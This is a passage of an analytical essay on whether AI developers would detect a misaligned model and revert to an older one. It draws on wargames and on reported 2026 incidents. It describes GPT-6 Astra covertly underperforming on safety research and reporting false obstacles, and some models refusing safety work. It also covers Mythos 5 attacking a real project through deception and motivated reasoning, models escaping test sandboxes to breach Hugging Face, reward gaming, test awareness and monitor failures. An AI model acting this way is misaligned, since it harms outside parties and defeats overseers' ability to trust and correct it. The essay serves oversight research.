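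Nobody is reported to have proposed returning to an older model. The players did want backups for restoring finance, food and health care systems, but restoring those systems would have left the AI as it was. They had little reason to think of an older model, because withdrawing the original from its developer's computers would not have stopped agents already running everywhere else, and no player represented the developer. The exercise's designers also gave the players courses of action to discuss, so the players did not have to come up with every option themselves.

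In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to protect itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans for continuing AI research during the crisis. They would have had to decide which AI to trust for defence, and an older model with no connection to the rogue agents might have been a reasonable choice. Smith and colleagues do not report any discussion of this option.

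RAND's Viral Uplift exercises are less relevant because they are about people misusing AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Withdrawing the AI model might prevent another virus, but it could not undo the release of the first.

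An exercise in Washington in April 2025 was closer to the situation at OpenBrain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a scenario that begins with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference follow, and then a report that China may have developed AGI. Participants played foreign governments and American agencies such as the CIA, and argued over how to verify the intelligence and contain the danger. Returning to an older model would have been a natural way to contain the AI if it had not yet escaped, but the institute does not report which measures the players chose. One player, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

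European officials faced a different obstacle in 2026, because in a fictional scenario their own government had funded the dangerous model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a model from a state-backed developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

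To act against the developer, the players had to harm a company the government considered a strategic asset and admit that the government had failed. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. A government that wanted to replace a misaligned model would likewise need evidence from the company with the most to lose, and would have to explain to the public why it had funded the model.

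The danger came from the people using FlowGPT, not from misalignment in the model. In the first turn, the cabinet could still have pressed the developer to return to a less capable version. The proposals that Shamir and colleagues summarise include restricting access to the model, but not returning to an earlier one. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so withdrawing FlowGPT would no longer have kept the capability away from criminals.

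### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record, with 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies, and a full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. The teams compete to develop what the designers call radically transformative AI.

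The recurring storylines give little reason to expect a company to step back by itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that companies generally emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation usually required government intervention, such as nationalisation or a partnership with industry. Deception was common even when teams agreed to slow down. Teams losing the race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

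Theft was one of the most common events across the games. Players stole either model weights or algorithmic secrets, so a rival could easily have kept using a copy of a model that its developer had withdrawn. Several teams also tended to reach transformative AI at about the same time, so if one company withdrew its model, the others' models would still have been in use.

None of the game's twelve recurring storylines includes a return to an older model, but players may still have tried it occasionally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their findings on a structured interview with the game's three lead facilitators, who looked back over nearly four years of play. Their summary could easily have left out a reversion that happened in only one or two games.

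| Exercise | Runs | Players | Could players return to an older model? | Did anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's games | About 25 before April 2025, with more since | About a dozen in Adler's game | Yes | No case published |
| Sentient Futures' animal welfare game | One in Warsaw, after two trial games | 19 | Probably, under rules adapted from the AI Futures Project | No case published |
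| The Endgame | One documented test | About 40 | Yes, if the game master allowed it | No case published |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 per run | They could recommend it, but it would not stop the escaped agents | No case reported |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | Unknown; it would not stop the pandemic | Unknown |
| Institute for Security and Technology's exercise | 1 | Not given | Probably, as a form of containment | Unknown |
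| RAND's European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 per run | They could press for it, with most effect in the first turn | Not among the summarised proposals |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually four teams | Unknown | Not among the twelve recurring storylines |

### What games are good for

Games are most useful for finding out what people have failed to prepare. Players who have to shut down dangerous systems within the hour soon ask which systems, who owns them and whether a switch exists, details that are easy to leave out of a written plan. The European officials found that they had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

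A game about reversion could expose similar gaps. Players would have to say where the company keeps the old weights, whether its current software can still run them, and who will take over the newer model's work. If the newer model had been running cybersecurity, as Agent-4 does, a player responsible for security would probably want to know who would protect the company's computers during the switch.

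Games also produce events that their designers did not plan. The commenter, for example, had never considered that a company might destroy itself as a strategy until it happened in the game. Written scenarios tend to leave such events out. MIRI calls *AI 2027* "unrealistically smooth" because the real future will contain strange events, but any particular one is too unlikely for a writer to include.

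Smith and colleagues at RAND use their exercises to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter, and to look for information and plans that would help in several possible crises. Rich Girven, also of RAND, describes the series as a way to bring structured feedback into a largely speculative field. Players don't have to predict what a real government would do for either purpose.

Writing a scenario can also reveal gaps in a plan. While drafting a later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that much of the technology needed to check compliance did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. Readers can also compare written forecasts with events, and *AI 2027* gives this as a reason for making concrete predictions and inviting others to publish their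 disagreements. The outcome of a game is much harder to check in this way.

### Why the results are weak evidence

If each group of players has a probability p of returning to an older model, the chance that none of four independent groups does so is (1 − p)⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.53. Four runs without a reversion are therefore too few to rule out that about half of all such groups would choose one. The Robot Insurgency exercises are even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs and a reversion would not have solved the players' problem.

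The players are also an unusual group. RAND invited officials and analysts who mostly worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. People who volunteer for a game about AI takeover are likely to worry about it already, so they may be readier to shut down a suspicious model than an executive whose company depends on it. But people playing a competitive game may also race harder than they would if real lives were at stake. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

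Facilitators have even more influence over what happens after a reversion than over whether players choose one. If a company's players order the return of an older model, the facilitator has to decide whether the newer model resists, how much research slows down and whether the older model can be trusted. The players' choice shows that they were willing to try a reversion, but the facilitator's guess or a roll of the dice determines whether it succeeds. One person who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures Project game wished that either could respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on a game master's hurried decisions.

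Adler expected a real superintelligence to make better plans than he could. In the AI Futures Project's early games, no AI player prepared an escape by planting a backdoor or letting a rival steal its weights, but perhaps only because nobody thought of it. A reader of *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggested having a large online audience play the AI together, so that it could at least think faster than the other players. This would help a little, but the AI's plans would still come from humans.

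The exercises also depend on one another. *AI 2027* drew on the early games and now supplies the starting position for new ones, including those that other groups run. If *AI 2027* is wrong about how quickly AI improves or how easily China can steal it, the players start with the same mistake. Agreement between the games and the scenario is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The lack of published records is perhaps the easiest of these problems to fix. RAND's AGI centre has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, while the Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift reports cover 14 runs between them. Most of the AI Futures Project's games have no public account of what the players tried. Organisers could publish a short log of each game, recording when players first suspected the AI, which responses they considered and what the facilitator decided. Without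 such logs, outsiders can't tell whether players rarely return to an older model or do so without anyone recording it.

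## Whether misalignment would be found, and believed, in time

After a tabletop exercise, the person who played the AI can tell everyone whether it was misaligned. A real developer has to find out for itself, usually while still relying on the model. The stories and games treat three separate steps as one. First, someone notices an anomaly, such as a strange test result or unusually poor work. Investigators then rule out innocent causes, such as a software fault, a badly written task or a lack of skill, and conclude that the model is misaligned. Finally, the company obtains proof strong enough to justify withdrawing the model.

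### The argument behind the slowdown ending

OpenBrain gets through all three steps in a matter of weeks. For a real company to do the same, three claims have to be true:

1. Signs of misalignment appear before the company trusts the model to design its successor.
2. Investigators can read the signs well enough to tell misalignment from innocent explanations.
3. Decisive proof follows within weeks.

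If signs of misalignment appear too late, a successor with the same aims may already be running when the company withdraws the model. If investigators can't interpret the signs, they may keep explaining them away. If proof takes a year, the company has to act on suspicion or keep using the model in the meantime. OpenBrain avoids most of this dilemma because it gets proof so quickly.

### What one alarm is worth

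Suppose a probe fires on 90% of misaligned models and 5% of sound ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are misaligned, the probe fires on 90 of them and on 45 of the 900 sound models, so a model that sets it off has a 67% chance (90/135) of being misaligned. If only 20 of the 1,000 are misaligned, the probe fires on 18 of them and on 49 sound models, and the chance falls to 27%.

Two members of OpenBrain's committee could therefore agree about the probe and still disagree about Agent-4, because one initially put the chance that it was misaligned at 10% and the other at 2%. Neither could look up the right starting estimate, since nobody has a large collection of advanced models whose true goals are known. The 90% is also uncertain. Researchers can measure it on models they deliberately made misaligned, but a model that became misaligned by accident may look different inside.

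Additional alarms help most when they are independent. In the example, an alarm is 18 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a sound one, so it multiplies the odds of misalignment by 18. A second alarm, from an independent probe with the same accuracy, would multiply them by 18 again. But if both probes look for thoughts about deception, a sound model that does safety research could set off both for the same innocent reason. If, among models that set off the first probe, the second fires on 80% of the sound ones and 95% of the misaligned ones, its alarm multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

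| Chance of misalignment before testing | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm | After a second alarm that mostly repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 97% | 70% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% | 30% |

If the saved versions of Agent-4 could talk to each other, they could coordinate their answers, so ten matching answers would be little stronger evidence than one.

False alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company's automated monitors flagged flaws in training environments (the simulated tasks a model practises on). Human reviewers dismissed some of these correct warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

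How much proof a company needs before withdrawing a model depends on how bad each mistake would be. If keeping a misaligned model would be nine times as bad as needlessly withdrawing a sound one, withdrawal is the better choice whenever the chance of misalignment is above 10%, so 27% would be more than enough to justify it. Leaders who insist on near-certainty are implicitly treating a needless withdrawal as by far the worse mistake.

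### A search that found no sabotage

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got false alarms when they looked for sabotage directly. In an April study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each task involved monitoring or changing an AI model, sometimes the assistant itself, and gave the assistant chances to do the work badly on purpose.

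An AI grader flagged some of the runs as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these, and every one was a false alarm. They found no sabotage by any of the four models.

This result is reassuring only to the extent that a misaligned model would have failed. As Souly and colleagues acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that nobody will catch it. Suppose such a model passes 90% of the time and an aligned model always passes. If the estimated chance of misalignment was 10% before the test, a pass lowers it to about 9%.

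When allowed to reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. More realistic simulations may not prevent this. On ordinary coding work, the best model could tell AISI's simulation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models compared found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, probably because few assistants yet get work with such high stakes. If companies start assigning that work routinely, models may suspect a test in real use too, which would make the simulations more representative.

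Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 also often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. Refusals are a nuisance, but a researcher who gets one knows the model hasn't done the work.

### Poor work that the monitors missed

In August 2026, OpenAI's staff began to see problems in safety work done with GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest model. Astra did not refuse the work, but it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One researcher was using Astra to evaluate sabotage by AI models, and the project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model, after which it moved quickly. OpenAI first noticed the pattern on 20 August, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the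 company's investigation.

OpenAI published that investigation, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, on 4 November. Its researchers built pairs of coding tasks from technically identical code, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, showed essentially no gap. Because the code was the same, the gap cannot be due to safety research being harder.

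Most of the shortfall, 5 percentage points, remained after the researchers removed the runs in which Astra openly refused. When they also removed the runs in which its chain of thought contained a decision to withhold help, the gap was still 4.7 points. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This links the poor work to ethical doubts but does not prove that the doubts caused it, since the runs with doubts may have differed in other ways.

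OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's covert underperformance. According to passages from OpenAI's study reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform in most of the sessions that staff complained about. In everyday use by OpenAI's staff, Astra wrote down a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. The true rates may be higher, because a monitor that looks for written decisions can't count any that Astra didn't write down.

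The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but it is still unknown why. IT之家 reports two findings, neither of which was enough to identify the cause. In certain tests, one of the automated graders used in that stage rated covert underperformance above both open refusal and finished work. When researchers subtracted one training dataset's changes to Astra's weights, the gap disappeared.

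OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra is too cautious, which fits with the gap growing 50% larger when Astra was told to be careful. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research, but it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down. Since OpenAI did not intend this behaviour, it has good evidence that Astra is misaligned, but none that the misalignment is adversarial.

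People who accepted these findings still disagreed about what to do next. Kokotajlo called them "terrifying if true" and asked for further investigation. Nate Soares of MIRI thought it was time to back off. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that the behaviour was misalignment but interpreted it as the model's discomfort with tasks such as training other models to break their rules. A company's leaders could have all the data they wanted and still disagree in the same way.

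### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two weeks after it first noticed the problem. At the release, it called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI publication Transformer, and said Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These results may be accurate, but a test for forbidden actions can easily miss a model that quietly does too little.

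OpenAI also kept working on later models. In an August interview that thezvi quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A large training run was on hold at the time. OpenAI introduced new safety and security requirements and then restarted the run on 28 August, eight days after it noticed Astra's poor safety work.

In November OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's own documentation, cited by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model shows more signs of recognising tests and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI therefore had a successor in use that was better at AI research before anyone had explained what was wrong with the earlier model. It plans to address the problem with new evaluations,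 new monitors and changes to the training of future models.

The stalled sabotage project is the only work known to have moved off Astra because of this problem. thezvi presumes that the replacement was Sol. If so, this was a small-scale reversion, and one researcher could make it because switching took almost no effort. The evidence at that point was a few wasted days, far too little to justify withdrawing Astra across the company.

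OpenAI acted more firmly on a model it had not yet released. It cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal testing reportedly showed more deception than in earlier models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. Internal tests can therefore produce evidence that a company will act on, at least when no customers depend on the model yet.

### Mythos 5 and the question of what it believed

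The main difficulty with Astra was noticing that anything was wrong. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, misbehaved much more openly in July 2026, but its behaviour was hard to interpret.

AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks and deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and used deception to win approval, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

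The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI found it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. They had no monitor designed to watch the test live, so they found the problem only because the model's activity also looked like a security breach.

Anthropic was already investigating its own tests, in which Claude models had reached real systems through a misconfigured connection. It reviewed 141,006 runs and, on 30 July, disclosed three incidents, one of which also involved Mythos 5. It considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation.

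By September Anthropic had changed its mind and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the history of the task, and the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. When the researchers restarted the original run with stronger hints that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

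Anthropic's monitors could make the same mistake. A new monitor Anthropic was trying out, which reads a model's chain of thought, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's argument that nothing was real. A company might count the model's explanation and the monitor's verdict as two pieces of reassuring evidence, even though the verdict was based only on that explanation. However, Anthropic's new real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably.

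In November, AISI published its own investigation of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model had relied on and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation. When asked, it usually answered, after about four added facts, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when allowed to continue, it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

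The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, as many real programmers do. Mythos 5 gave bad arguments more often than any other model they compared, and all of these arguments favoured continuing the attack, whereas honest mistakes would sometimes have favoured stopping. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", most likely because it wanted to finish its task. They would need details of its training to say why.

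AISI next ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Anthropic's later model Opus 5 and none for its still newer Opus 5.5. But the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. AISI cannot tell how much of the drop in attempts comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

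The measured rate of misbehavior also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's simulation of its incident, Opus 5 misbehaved roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Someone deciding whether Opus 5 was safe enough to keep could have cited that 30% or the 1% measured on another test.

### What happened to Mythos 5

Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users on the day it found the incident. That was a withdrawal, but as a tester, AISI could simply stop testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal evaluations too. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then restarted the evaluations and most of the training with tighter isolation and monitoring.

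Anthropic did not withdraw Mythos 5. At the end of August, it was still drawing up safety practices for the partners with access to the model. It tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to see whether newer models behaved better, and it has not described moving any work back to an older model.

Anthropic had gone back in a more limited way that February, while training an earlier model called Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. They discarded three days of training, resumed from a saved version that had not learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. This was not a reversion, because the model was still in training. But with only three days of work to lose, the company acted on odd behaviour without first having to prove anything about the model's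 goals.

### Good detective work, but slow

These cases give some support to the view that developers would notice a misaligned model. Staff complained about bad work, a security team noticed strange traffic, and researchers compared matched tasks or edited the information given to a model. These methods exposed the problems without any breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described another case, in which limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Anthropic also abandoned its own more flattering explanation within two months, which is some evidence that a company would believe bad news about its model.

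Slow detection is a bigger problem. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes that the earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so it might not have started one without that disclosure. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. By contrast, the alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

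OpenAI took almost eleven weeks to go from the first signs of Astra's underperformance to a published study, and it still had not found the cause. It could probably have moved faster in an emergency. But at Agent-4's pace, a delay of that length would have allowed almost eleven years' worth of algorithmic progress.

The real models were also easier to catch than Agent-4 would be. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its incidents, and OpenAI found no strategy behind Astra's poor work. Mythos 5 tried to disguise its actions in AISI's test, but it was trying to complete a task, not to protect a long-term plan. Agent-4, by contrast, prepared for comparisons like OpenAI's matched tasks. Some real models may also already hide their misalignment well, and they would be missing from any list of known cases.

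OpenAI's investigation suggests that keeping the previous model running is a cheap precaution. The stalled project looked suspicious because another model could do the work, and Astra's performance gap on the matched tasks stood out because Sol performed evenly on them. An older model can reveal a fault this way only if it does not have the same fault. At OpenBrain, Agent-3 would be a doubtful comparison for Agent-4, because Agent-4 began as a copy of it.

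## Whether companies and governments would agree to step back

Even with proof that a model is misaligned, someone has to decide to stop using it. In *AI 2027*, the vote to slow down passes six to four. The four who vote against it have a serious argument, because OpenBrain will lose most of its research speed while DeepCent is only two months behind. A real company would also have to persuade the researchers who use the model every day, and probably its board and investors.

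### What OpenBrain gives up

With Agent-4, OpenBrain does as much algorithmic research in one month as it would do in 70 months without AI. With Safer-1 it does 20 months' worth, so it needs three and a half months to match one month of research with Agent-4.

How long a two-month lead would last after this slowdown depends on the rival's speed. Suppose OpenBrain averaged about 50 times the speed of unaided research over those two months, so its lead is worth 100 months of unaided research. If DeepCent then works at 70 times that speed while OpenBrain works at 20, DeepCent gains 50 months' worth every month and draws level in two. If DeepCent manages only 45, it needs four months. In the story, DeepCent has roughly caught up by December, two months after the vote, so the dissenters were right that OpenBrain would lose its lead. OpenBrain stays in the race because the President gives it computing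 power taken from its competitors.

The progress multiplier excludes gains from buying more chips, and a company that returns to an older model keeps its chips. Suppose that, without any help from AI, half of a company's progress would come from better algorithms and half from more computing power. With a multiplier of 70, the company then progresses 35.5 times as fast as normal (half of 70, plus a half), and with a multiplier of 20, 10.5 times as fast. Progress that took a month before the switch still takes 3.4 months afterward, because algorithms account for nearly all of the progress at such high multipliers. Counting the gains from computing power makes a much bigger difference at multipliers near today's.

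| Fall in the multiplier | Time needed for a month's algorithmic research | Time needed for a month's overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 70 to 20 (Agent-4 to Safer-1) | 3.5 months | 3.4 months |
| 70 to 25 (Agent-4 to Agent-3) | 2.8 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 to 1 (all AI help lost) | 2 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 to 1.5 (some AI help lost) | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |

A company that returns to an older model early gives up much less than one that waits until AI does most of its research, but the evidence of misalignment is likely to be weaker at that stage.

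### What real companies would give up in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how much research the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) finish without help. From March to October, the share they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If OpenAI went back to its March agents, people would have to take over about half of the shorter tasks that agents now complete and more than 60% of the longer ones.

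That is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The loss would also vary by task. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

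OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, which is about as long as OpenBrain takes to regain Agent-4's capability. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff in a separate question. Some researchers may have imagined having no agents at all, in which case they would give up less to keep from going back to last spring's agents. But Infobae reports another poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024. Researchers clearly expect that reverting to older models would set back their work.

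METR, an outside organisation, estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. As quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared the company's recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and METR attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

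METR's figure measures how fast the models improve on well-specified tasks, so it is not quite a progress multiplier, but it allows a rough estimate of how much AI help speeds up progress. If AI accounts for more than half of the extra speed, Anthropic's pace without AI would fall from 2 to between 1 and 1.5, and a month's progress would take between 1.3 and 2 months. Going back by one model should slow progress less than losing AI help entirely.

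Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The gain for the company as a whole was only twofold, which suggests that employees overestimate the help, or that much of the work they speed up was not what held the company back. Either way, employees asked to return to Mythos 5 might expect to lose half their output, even though the company would lose far less.

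For now, a leading company would lose weeks of progress for each month a reversion lasted, compared with years at OpenBrain. This may soon change. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn once and restored twice

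The most familiar reversion involved a consumer product, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about a day. It later explained that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off before the launch, but that it had gone ahead because its standard tests and trials with users looked good.

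In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu. Many users were upset, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. GPT-5 stayed in service, so this was not a reversion. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The April case shows that a company can restore an older model quickly if it has kept the weights and the software to run them, and that it can do so without fully explaining what went wrong. But OpenAI gave up almost nothing. The two versions of GPT-4o were about equally capable, the older one had been running only days before, the change pleased customers, and it didn't slow OpenAI's research.

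User pressure would also work differently for an internal model. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had become too flattering. Anthropic's fastest researchers use models that the company has never released, so outsiders would not notice if one started to misbehave and could not complain if the company kept it. The August protest suggests that people who love a released model may fight its removal even if it is dangerous.

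### A research model that OpenAI locked away

The closest case to Agent-4's shutdown came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected the test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that it might have the test answers. OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable research prototype that it had never planned to release.

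OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, but Sol stayed in service. Encryption preserves the weights but makes it harder to restart the model on a whim, so it is somewhere between switching a model off and deleting it.

There was a reasonable case for treating the two models differently, because Sol's customers used it with safeguards that OpenAI had turned off for the test. But Sol was also the only one of the two with customers. OpenAI has not said how much research the prototype was doing or which model took over its work, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI gave up.

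OpenAI accepted greater disruption in the weeks that followed. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI also stopped its best models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers until it had checked each type of work. It said these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring it introduced uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

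OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. Monitors had caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

An 11-day stop at twice the normal pace loses 22 days of ordinary progress. At Agent-4's multiplier of 70, it would lose more than two years of algorithmic research. OpenAI's patience in 2026 is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us much about what the company would do with that much more progress at stake.

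These episodes also suggest that pausing an activity is easier to agree on than keeping a model out of use for months. Under the rules OpenAI introduced in August, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. No executive has to weigh the company's lead over its rivals first. No automatic rule at OpenAI is known to require keeping a model out of use for months.

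### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, doubts that even very strong evidence would end disagreement over whether to step back. In an August 2024 essay, he imagined a company that uses AI for most of its research and catches the model trying to escape. The safety staff want to stop using it. Their colleagues answer that this was one strange incident, that models do strange things all the time, and that competitors are close behind. The incident would alarm people who already expected AI to scheme, but others, possibly including the person in charge, could explain it away.

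Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, had earlier thought it plausible that developers would promise to stop using any model they caught trying to escape. *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this the "catch-then-shut-down plan" and admits that it may seem to ask absurdly little of a company. A company might still refuse. The article says that once staff have caught one escape attempt, they can probably catch similar ones easily, so a manager could argue for keeping the model and watching it more closely.

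Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers developers who knowingly keep using a scheming model. According to the paper, such a developer might at least spend far more of its resources on reducing the risk. Catching the model would then still help, though much less than if the developer withdrew it.

Events in 2026 fit this fairly well. After models had broken out of tests and attacked real organisations, OpenAI kept Sol, Anthropic kept Mythos 5, and both companies added controls. But neither company had found a model pursuing a long-term plan against its developer. A company that responds to recklessness with stronger controls could still decide to withdraw a model that it finds scheming.

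Legal liability is one of several reasons to expect more cooperation than Shlegeris fears. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards. An executive who kept using the company's model after being warned in a memo that it was scheming would be in a very weak legal position if the model later caused damage.

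Public anger could also influence the decision. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that Rep. Casar called the incident "extremely alarming" and urged mandatory safety testing. Companies that depend on government contracts or are about to go public have good reason to avoid a scandal. But the public can only react to a problem it knows about, and in *AI 2027* it takes a whistleblower to reveal the problem.

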